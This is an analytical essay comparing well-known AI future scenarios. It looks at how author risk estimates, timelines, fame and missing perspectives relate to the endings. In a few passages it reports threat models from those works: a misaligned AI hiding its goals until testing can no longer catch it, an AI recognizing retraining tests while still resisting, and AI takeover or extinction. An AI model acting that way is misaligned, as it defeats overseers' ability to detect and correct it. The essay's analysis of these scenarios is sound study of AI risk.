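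Chance could also produce this pattern. Two extinction endings can be assigned to six works in 15 ways, and in three of those both go to the three works with the highest estimates. So even if beliefs had nothing to do with endings, we would see this pattern one time in five. The works also aren't independent, since Kokotajlo worked on two of them and Alexander helped write one of those two.

Of the six scenarios, only Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *AI 2027* and Alexander's sketch are predictive. In two of the three pairs they form, the higher risk estimate goes with the worse ending, and the third pair is a tie. The only good ending belongs to the author with the lowest estimate, which would happen by chance one time in three. A serious test would need more authors who had not contributed to one another's work. With six predictive scenarios, half of them ending badly, estimates and endings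 would match perfectly by chance one time in 20.

Missing estimates could easily change the pattern. Laine's *A History of the Future* ends without a takeover, and it counts as a predictive work because a links post reproduced by Scene Wiki's *L Rudolf L* describes it as tracking what he thinks will happen. The scenario strengthens the pattern if Laine's p(doom) is 5 percent, but is a striking exception if it is 85 percent.

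The most informative pair is *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo gave nearly the same risk estimate when he published each, but their endings are very different. *AI 2040* is prescriptive, so its ending is probably better compared with his estimate of the risk if governments follow the plan. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even under Plan A there is roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone. At 15 percent, someone who writes the most likely outcome would choose a happy ending.

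Using risk estimates conditional on each work's premise would make the pattern tidier, but also close to circular. The premise of Amodei's essay, for example, itself makes the risk near zero. An author who can choose the premise can make either ending likely. The author's overall risk estimate then affects the ending mainly by influencing which premise the author finds worth writing about.

### Early dates and bad endings

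More scenarios contain dates than come with risk estimates. Except for *AI 2027*, this table leaves out works with open or multiple endings. It also leaves out Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because their case for extinction doesn't depend on a year.

| Work | When advanced AI arrives | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Smarter than Nobel Prize winners, as early as 2026 | Broad prosperity |
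| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | Takes over within about two years of early 2025 | AI takeover with survivors |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Extinction |
| *A History of the Future* | AI does AI research from about 2028 | No AI takeover |
| Alexander's most likely future | AGI in 2031 | Broad prosperity |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | Extremely abundant intelligence in the 2030s | Broad prosperity |
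| *AI 2040* | Superintelligence in 2040 | Broad prosperity |

If takeover and extinction count as bad endings and the others as good, ten pairs of works have one of each and the other 11 are ties. The work with the bad ending has the earlier date in eight of the ten pairs. The two exceptions both involve Amodei's essay. If dates were unrelated to endings, both bad endings would fall among the three earliest works one time in seven.

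Only four of these works are predictive, counting Altman's essay, which reads like a forecast. *AI 2027* gives the earliest date for its milestone and is the only one that ends badly, so in all three pairs whose endings differ, the work with the earlier date has the worse ending. That would happen by chance one time in four. The works also date different milestones, and Altman's is so vague that another reader might date it years earlier or later.

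The dates in a story can also differ from the author's own timeline. According to Hamamoto, in July 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for superintelligence was 2029, eleven years before it arrives in *AI 2040*.

Early dates may still make endings worse, because they leave governments and the public less time to respond. In *AI 2027*, seven months pass between the first AI that is better than the best human programmers and the committee's vote on whether to slow down. The European Union took more than three years to get its AI Act from proposal to law. By the time of the vote, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours, the company's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of research progress every week. The public first hears of Agent-4 from a leaked memo, so voters, courts and parliaments have only weeks to act.

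Alignment research needs time as well. When 80,000 Hours asked why companies couldn't fix problems as they appeared, Kokotajlo answered that a clever misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer had to, so testing wouldn't reveal the worst failures. Developers might have to abandon several training runs and start over with a different design, and safety measures could slow each run. He thinks three months would be far too short, and even a decade might not be enough for human researchers without AI help. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people.

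The length of the slowdown in a scenario can change which ending is most likely, even if the author's beliefs about how hard alignment is stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that an author thinks the delay needed to solve alignment is equally likely to be any length from zero to ten years. A three-month slowdown would then have a 2.5 percent chance of being long enough, and a five-year slowdown would have a 50 percent chance.

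Clymer's story relies on the same shortage of time. Researchers at the company notice that they can't follow their AI's thinking, but mostly ignore the problem because they are racing commercial rivals and other countries.

Laine's scenario is the best example of an early date that doesn't lead to disaster. Amodei's essay gives an even earlier date but assumes success from the start. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, researchers know by 2027 how to train a model so that it will accept later changes to its goals, and Anthropic shares the discovery with OpenAI and Google. When a reader complained that progress seemed to slow around 2030 for no clear reason, Laine replied that it doesn't. After 2028 AIs do research at unprecedented speed, but they still have to run expensive experiments, and hardly anything in the wider world is held back by a lack of intelligence. People have years to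 adapt because factories, laws and habits change slowly.

Readers disputed both assumptions. One thought that AIs would soon be able to recognize the tests for resistance to retraining, so a model that passed might still be resisting. Someone in the same discussion guessed that superintelligence would need only a year or two to build a robot economy that grows like grass. A reader who accepts those objections will expect a worse ending even if the dates stay the same.

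Laine also doubted that AI companies could replace the US government, arguing that politicians are good at recognizing threats to their power. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the outside world would still look much the same when the companies reached superintelligence. If he is right, politicians may recognize the threat too late.

A late date doesn't guarantee safety either. Hammond's essays put the most dangerous moment around 2045, after two decades in which AI has weakened the governments that might have dealt with it.

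### Beliefs, worldviews and fame

The simplest explanation for a link between estimates and endings is that authors write what they believe. Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team tried to do this on the most important points. The known order of events supports this explanation, although the evidence concerns Kokotajlo's general outlook rather than his risk estimate. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo says people knew him as a cheerful optimist until his AI timelines began to collapse in 2020, a year before he published *What 2026 looks like* and about four years before the first draft of *AI 2027*.

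A single worldview may also produce both the risk estimate and the ending. Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree about whether one AI could overpower everybody else at once. A person who thinks it could will give a higher risk estimate and will also find a quick, clean extinction easier to write. The estimate itself may then have no effect on the ending. If that author lowered the estimate for an unrelated reason, such as better odds of a treaty, the story might stay the same until the treaty became part of the plot.

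An author's worldview seems to explain the ending better than a risk estimate does, but that worldview has to include more than short timelines. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that many people at the leading AI companies expect something like *AI 2027*. Amodei and Altman also expect very powerful AI soon, yet both wrote stories of abundance. The ending seems to depend most on whether the author thinks people will control the AI once it arrives. Buterin also considers whether others could defend themselves if people don't control it.

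Fame could also create a link between authors' beliefs and their endings that doesn't exist among scenarios in general. Suppose there are 40 scenarios, ten for each combination of worried or unworried author and good or bad ending, so that beliefs and endings are unrelated. Suppose also that half of the stories that match their author's reputation become famous, but only one in ten of the others do. The famous ones would be five catastrophes by worried authors, five happy stories by unworried authors, and one of each mismatched kind, so ten of the 12 would match their authors' beliefs.

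Something like this is plausible for AI scenarios. A company chief's vision of cured diseases and a safety researcher's account of extinction are both easy to describe in a headline. A company chief who wrote about extinction would also get attention, but a safety researcher who wrote about slow, ordinary progress might not. Fame also affects which estimates become public, because interviewers ask well-known authors for their p(doom) and editors put the scariest answers in titles. Laine and Clymer may have estimates that nobody has publicized.

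### Whether imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Writing a bleak ending might also raise an author's risk estimate, since someone who spends a year describing the end of the world may come to find it more likely. Psychologists have tested the general idea, though not on people who write AI scenarios.

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reported two experiments. Just before the 1976 US presidential election, some participants imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought its imagined winner was more likely to win than the other group did. In the other experiment, people imagined the University of Pittsburgh's football team having a good or a bad season. Sixty-three percent of those who had imagined a good season predicted that the team would play in a major postseason game, compared with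 40 percent of those who hadn't. Imagining a bad season made no significant difference.

Later researchers mostly extended this work instead of repeating it exactly. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, found that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest judged that event more likely to happen to them. They also sent researchers door to door to describe the benefits of cable television to some residents and ask others to imagine enjoying them. About 47 percent of the second group later subscribed, compared with 20 percent of the first.

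In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told 120 students about an invented illness. Some were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and low energy, and others were given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. But when the symptoms were hard to picture, imagining the disease made it seem less likely.

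This result may be the most relevant one for *AI 2027*, whose team couldn't write a realistic good ending that didn't depend on luck. They may have been right to treat that difficulty as evidence, because a good future that several well-informed people can't describe plausibly is probably hard to reach. But the experiment suggests that difficulty imagining something can make it seem less likely even when the difficulty is poor evidence. Diplomats, for example, might have found the treaty easier to write than the rogue AI.

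A study of a subject closer to extinction had a different result. Plous (1989), in *Thinking the Unthinkable*, asked several hundred people to imagine a nuclear war in vivid detail. Their estimates of the chance of war didn't differ significantly from those of people who hadn't imagined one. Perhaps the outcome was too terrible for people to accept, or they already had firm opinions about nuclear war. Both explanations could also apply to AI safety researchers, who have usually thought about extinction for years before they write a story about it.

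But experts show the effect too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. As they considered more ways for events to unfold, the probabilities they gave to competing outcomes rose until they added up to far more than 100 percent. Experts with more flexible thinking styles were more prone to this, though they were otherwise better forecasters.

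If imagining an ending made authors think it more likely, writing the hopeful *AI 2040* should have made Kokotajlo less worried. His estimate fell from 70–80 percent to 70 percent between the two scenarios, but the change is too small to mean much, and a year of AI news may also have affected it. The participants in most of these experiments spent minutes imagining an event they had no strong views about. Kokotajlo had been forecasting AI for years, so writing a story would probably have changed his estimate less.

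## Whose perspectives are missing among the authors

Most of the authors compared so far study AI, sell it or advise governments about it, so their stories can't show how other kinds of people would end a scenario. This table returns to the 24 people who wrote the best-known works and lists groups that seem to be rare among them. It relies on public biographies, and one person can count in several rows.

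| Group | Authors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Economists | 1 (Hammond) |
| Historians | None |
| Serving public officials | None, though Cass-Beggs came from the OECD |
| Workers outside technology, research, policy and business | 1 (Alexander, a psychiatrist) |
| Women | 3 (Erkers, Özcan and Petrini) |
| People based outside the United States and Europe | 2 (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, both in Canada) |
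| Researchers who mainly study the present harms of AI | None |
| Skeptics of rapid progress | No clear case |

The list covers well-known works in English, so a "none" doesn't mean nobody in the group has written a scenario. A wider range of authors wouldn't necessarily write happier endings. Some of the missing groups worry less about AI than the current authors, but others worry about different things or know more about how governments fail.

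### Economists and historians

The record of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay suggests that economists and historians could help most with predicting AI's social effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the essay's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social effects were, on the whole, not even in the right direction. Kokotajlo conceded this to one of them on a podcast.

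Many economists who study AI seem to expect it to change work slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy, yet they place their labor forecast toward the aggressive end of the range among these economists. One reason to expect delay is that AI speeds up some steps of a process but not others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If a new drug needed four years of discovery and six years of trials, cutting discovery to a month would still leave a total of just over six years, making the whole process only about 1.6 times as fast.

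An author who took such delays seriously would change both the happy and the bad endings. Amodei's cures would arrive later, and so would the robots that let the AI in *AI 2027* do without people. It's less clear whether the delay would make anyone safer, because people would have more time to notice that an AI was misaligned, but a patient AI would also have more time to make itself indispensable.

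Historians could supply precedents, though not all of them suggest slow change. Skeptics often cite the slow spread of electricity, while some of the people most worried about AI cite species that died out after humans arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that AI's social effects three to five years from now are "anyone's guess". If they are right, a team with economists and historians might write a wider range of endings but be no better at predicting which one will happen.

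### Officials and workers

Officials do write AI scenarios, but often only for colleagues. Security and intelligence officials helped with the Canadian set at the Ottawa workshop, a rare case of officials contributing to scenarios the public can read. Outside groups also sometimes place people in government. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp's position paper for AlgorithmWatch, describes how an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

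Officials know especially well how long institutions take to act. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious. Someone who had worked on modernizing a system like that might find the hopeful ending of *AI 2040* harder to believe, because it depends on two rival governments successfully inspecting the world's AI chips. But they might also doubt the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which officials come to rely on an AI for nearly everything within a few months.

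Workers lose their jobs in many of these stories but have less say in them than officials. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, found that people with less education were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. This is only a rough guide to workers' views, because AI also threatens many jobs that require a degree.

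Workers writing scenarios might pay more attention to who holds power after the jobs are gone. A paralegal or truck driver could ask what would stop a later government from cutting the dividend that most Americans live on in *AI 2040*. People whose work nobody needs can't threaten to strike, and if they also lost their political influence, the ending would look more like rule by a small group than broad prosperity. An author who took this seriously might also include riots or a government elected to stop AI, either of which could make the ending better or worse.

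### Women

Women co-wrote two of the fourteen works, the Brussels set and *AI Pathways*. That is 14 percent of the works, but only about 7 percent when weighted by readership as earlier, because neither is in the top readership tier.

Women tend to expect less good from AI than men do. In a Pew Research Center report published in April 2025, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found that 22 percent of American men and 12 percent of women thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among AI experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women thought so. Male experts were also more likely than female experts to feel more excited than concerned about AI (53 versus 30 percent) and to expect it to benefit them personally (81 versus 64 percent).

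The gender gap is wider among experts than among the general public in percentage points, as McClain and colleagues describe, but in both groups men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to expect AI to have a positive effect. Among female experts, 36 percent expected a positive effect, compared with 22 percent of men in the general public. Adding women who work on AI might therefore change the endings less than adding people of either sex who don't work on it.

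Lack of experience with AI probably doesn't explain the whole difference. According to The Persistent's *The AI Gender Gap Is Narrowing*, newer Pew research found that about as many American women as men now use chatbots. Two years earlier, men were 11 percentage points more likely to use them. Women still have less confidence and trust in AI.

This fits older research on other dangers. In a survey of about 1,500 Americans that James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported in 1994, white men rated a long list of health and environmental hazards as less risky than white women and people of color did. Psychologists call this difference the "white male effect". About 30 percent of the white men, who rated the risks very low, accounted for most of it. They tended to be richer, better educated and more trusting of institutions than everyone else.

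AI scenarios seem to be an exception, because their mostly male authors include some of the people most worried about extinction. Trust may explain this, since the men in the 1994 survey who saw little danger trusted the people in charge, while Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he no longer did. Pew's figures suggest that if more of the authors were women, scenarios would have fewer happy endings or more qualified ones. The figures don't show that more scenarios would end in extinction, because Pew didn't ask whether AI would kill everyone or take over.

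Race is harder to study because, as eWeek notes, too few Black or Hispanic experts responded to Pew's survey for Pew to analyze their answers separately. The expert surveys therefore have some of the same gaps as the scenarios.

### Authors outside the United States and Europe

Most people who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, are white men from wealthy Western countries, according to *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), which relies on a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. That paper is about scholars, not scenario authors, but the two groups overlap. The table includes no Asian, African or Latin American authors, perhaps partly because it doesn't cover scenarios written in languages such as Chinese, Portuguese or Arabic.

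Authors from other countries might be no less worried about AI than Americans. In the survey by Poushter and colleagues, roughly half of adults in Brazil and Australia were more concerned than excited about AI, about the same as in the United States. But the median across all 25 countries was 34 percent, and in 15 of them the largest group was equally concerned and excited.

The missing authors' endings might differ more on who shares in the benefits. An author in Nairobi might treat the gap between the American and foreign dividends in *AI 2040* as exclusion, or have other countries demand better terms before joining the deal.

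### Researchers of present harms

People who study what AI is already doing, such as discriminating between job applicants or helping governments watch their citizens, often object to the whole subject of superintelligence. Müller and Spielkamp say AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but they think writers on superintelligence treat a speculative technology as inevitable, so the public debates how to align it instead of whether anyone should build it.

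Müller and Spielkamp also complain of false precision. If someone multiplies a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm happening now, even though the 1 percent is only an opinion. They add that such calculations look neutral because almost everyone opposes extinction, but draw attention away from questions of rights and power on which people disagree. In their view, this suits AI companies because a distant catastrophe doesn't threaten this year's profits.

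The objection about inevitability is hard to apply to *AI 2040*, in which governments delay superintelligence for a decade. The argument about future generations is also weaker against scenario authors than against philosophers, because an extinction in 2030 would kill people who are alive today. With about eight billion people in the world, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. But the 1 percent would itself be an opinion, so the complaint about precision still applies.

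Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, is much harsher and calls speculation about AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless". He usefully points out that talk of aligning AI with human values assumes that people's interests are compatible. An author who assumed that interests conflict would have to say whose values the AI ended up with, a question that is easy to skip in a story about "aligned AI".

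Critics of long-term thinking could write frightening scenarios too. Müller and Spielkamp sketch a path on which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with threats to its existence. A scenario based on this path could end as badly as *AI 2027*, even if no AI had goals of its own. Müller and Spielkamp consider the path about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they admit that their claim about neglected risks needs more research.

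Other researchers in this area imagine better futures, but without dates. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a small sample of three texts: one by MIRI, a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on marginalized communities. MIRI warns that superintelligence will destroy us, and Andreessen expects technology to solve every material problem. DAIR wants communities to help shape technology and to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them. Of the six endings, a managed slowdown is closest to DAIR's view, but DAIR wants to reject particular uses of AI rather than cap how capable it gets. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticize all three groups for treating the future as more fixed than it is. They think some critics of present harms have also become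 fatalistic because these critics see the harms as too deeply rooted for reform to work.

The usual reply is that forecasting AI is a technical job. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team says that AI will probably start improving itself within two to ten years, and will become capable enough to make most ordinary objections moot. The team cites its forecasts of timelines and takeoff as evidence. Checking these forecasts requires knowledge of training methods, chips and research experiments, which a human rights lawyer usually doesn't have.

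AI specialists have good reason to choose a scenario's dates, and Kokotajlo's record on technical predictions supports this. They have less reason to choose the ending without outside input. The misaligned AI in *AI 2027* came from what the team already believed, and the votes, leaks and treaties in its two endings were AI specialists' guesses about politics.

### Why some skeptics don't write scenarios

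The best-known alternative to *AI 2027* is an essay without a plot, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and that people can and should stay in control of it. In their view, companies may improve AI quickly, but it takes time to turn a new method into products, persuade people to use them and reorganize work around them. In the world they describe, controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's work. They don't expect the transition to be painless, and list inequality among the likely results.

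Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider themselves skeptics, and say that people would call their view skeptical only in the Silicon Valley bubble. But they reject a fast takeoff and think superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent. A scenario based on their essay would end with AI as an ordinary technology. Among the fourteen works, that ending appears only in sets of scenarios such as the Brussels and Canadian ones, whose authors included it for variety.

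The *AI 2027* team has asked them what they think 2027 will look like, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. When the team asks about 2035 or 2045, they decline to write a scenario because they consider scenario writing "only a meaningful activity within their worldview". They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about factories, but not about computers. They also believe that institutions and voters can still choose between very different futures.

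This position is consistent, but it leaves readers to imagine for themselves how slow change would feel, year by year, while *AI 2027* gives them names, votes and dates. Lunt's rival predictions for 2027 show that someone who finds the scenario far too fast can still write down specific alternatives.

Other critics would have to accept ideas they reject before they could write a scenario. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, which makes it hard to write about what "AI" will do next. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, says that such language misdirects public concern whether the speaker is panicking or selling something. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate. The education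 writer Audrey Watters objects even to the label "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). These critics also disagree with one another, so they would have trouble settling on a single skeptical scenario.

### The argument against risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the probabilities that many scenario authors use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters can justify a probability from past cases or from a reliable theory, and that neither exists for extinction by AI. Car insurers have records of millions of drivers, and astronomers can calculate asteroid risk because the physics is well understood. Forecasters of AI extinction have only their own judgment.

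A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate about rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same except that she never goes below 1 percent. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting, and that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment in the safety community.

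Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against governments that treat a 10 percent estimate as a measurement. It doesn't show that the risk is small, because a forecaster who said one in a million would have no better evidence. No one can avoid such judgments completely. Narayanan and Kapoor call the future they describe the "median outcome", which is a judgment about probability even though they don't put a number on the alternatives. A government that decides to wait is also judging that the risk is low enough to do so.

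### Where the two sides agree

In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop meant to find strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, the attempt failed. Carlini then drafted a statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised until it matched their views. Asterisk Magazine published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

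The statement has 11 points of agreement. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both think the result would not be normal at all if this happened within a decade. They expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, but wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that today's AIs shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous.

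They still disagree about most of what an ending depends on:

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) | Not soon; people will still beat the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| What limits progress? | Very little, once AI fully automates AI research | Experience in the real world, which takes time to get |
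| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Yes for weaker systems, but probably not for superhuman ones | Other forms of control will help to manage it |

If each side had written a scenario from these beliefs in 2025, the two might have been hard to tell apart for the first few years. Including the missing skeptics would therefore change how the scenarios end much more than how they begin.

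Both sides have changed their views since then. They had agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but by July 2026 Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence was 2029. In a talk that month, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" something like AI self-improvement breaks the pattern. He and Kapoor are now helping to start a research organization that will, among other things, try to measure how close AI is to improving itself. They still think institutions will limit the pace of change, but they are watching for self-improvement, which the *AI 2027* team considers decisive.

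### What happens when other people take part

Academic researchers often ask non-experts to help with scenarios. *Scenarios in Computing Research*, by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, reviewed 59 papers from the decade to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore new technologies, 21 of them mainly about AI. People without professional training in the technology or the field wrote all the scenarios in a fifth of the papers, and had an important part in writing or judging them in 64 percent. By that standard, nearly all of the 24 people who wrote the famous AI scenarios are experts.

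Taking part doesn't always mean having much influence. Barnett and colleagues sort the papers by how much power participants had:

| Level | What participants do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Give feedback or choose between options | 21 |
| Include | Change scenarios that researchers wrote | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create them, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the process and decide the outcome | 5 |

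The other three papers involved only their authors. The reviewers of *AI 2027* would probably fall under "include", since they could change a draft but not its premise.

In one of the papers at the "own" level, ovaHimba people in Namibia and Angola walked through their communities together and discussed what green energy could do for them. In other projects, journalists played a Dungeons & Dragons-style game to explore how a tool for spotting deepfakes should work, and social housing tenants adapted researchers' ideas about smart devices to their own homes. The participants knew things about daily life that the researchers didn't. But most of the projects focused on a particular technology and its users, so they don't show how the participants would end a story about superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues also searched only one computing library, in English, and left out fields such as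 law and futures studies.

The Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest came closer to testing this. Wagner, a contestant, describes it in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. The institute received about 150 entries and chose 20 finalists. The *AI 2027* team attracted far fewer alternative scenarios with its $2,500 offer, which suggests that more money attracts more writers, though the contest also asked for a different kind of work.

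The finalists included a Kenyan team, whose entry replaces today's political divisions with "digital nations." Another entry was a left-wing utopia in which citizens chosen by lot govern and AI lets people talk to animals. In Wagner's own entry, prediction markets and new forms of voting help governments make wiser decisions. In one of the less cheerful worlds, AGI hardly affects practical life, narrower AI transforms everything, and most people neither know nor care about the difference. Seven insiders with backgrounds in AI governance and existential risk also entered, with a future that reminded Wagner of a UN report.

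The contest is only a partial test because the institute asked for a "plausible, aspirational future" in which people live alongside AGI. A scenario ending in extinction couldn't win, so we can't tell from the entries whether a wider pool of writers would be gloomier or more hopeful. The finalists disagreed most visibly about who governs. The Kenyan team did away with existing countries, whereas *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both depend on what the US and Chinese governments decide. One team can't represent Kenya, let alone Africa, and the judges may have favored unusual ideas. The institute could have learned more by also asking each team how likely it thought its world was and what it expected to happen instead.
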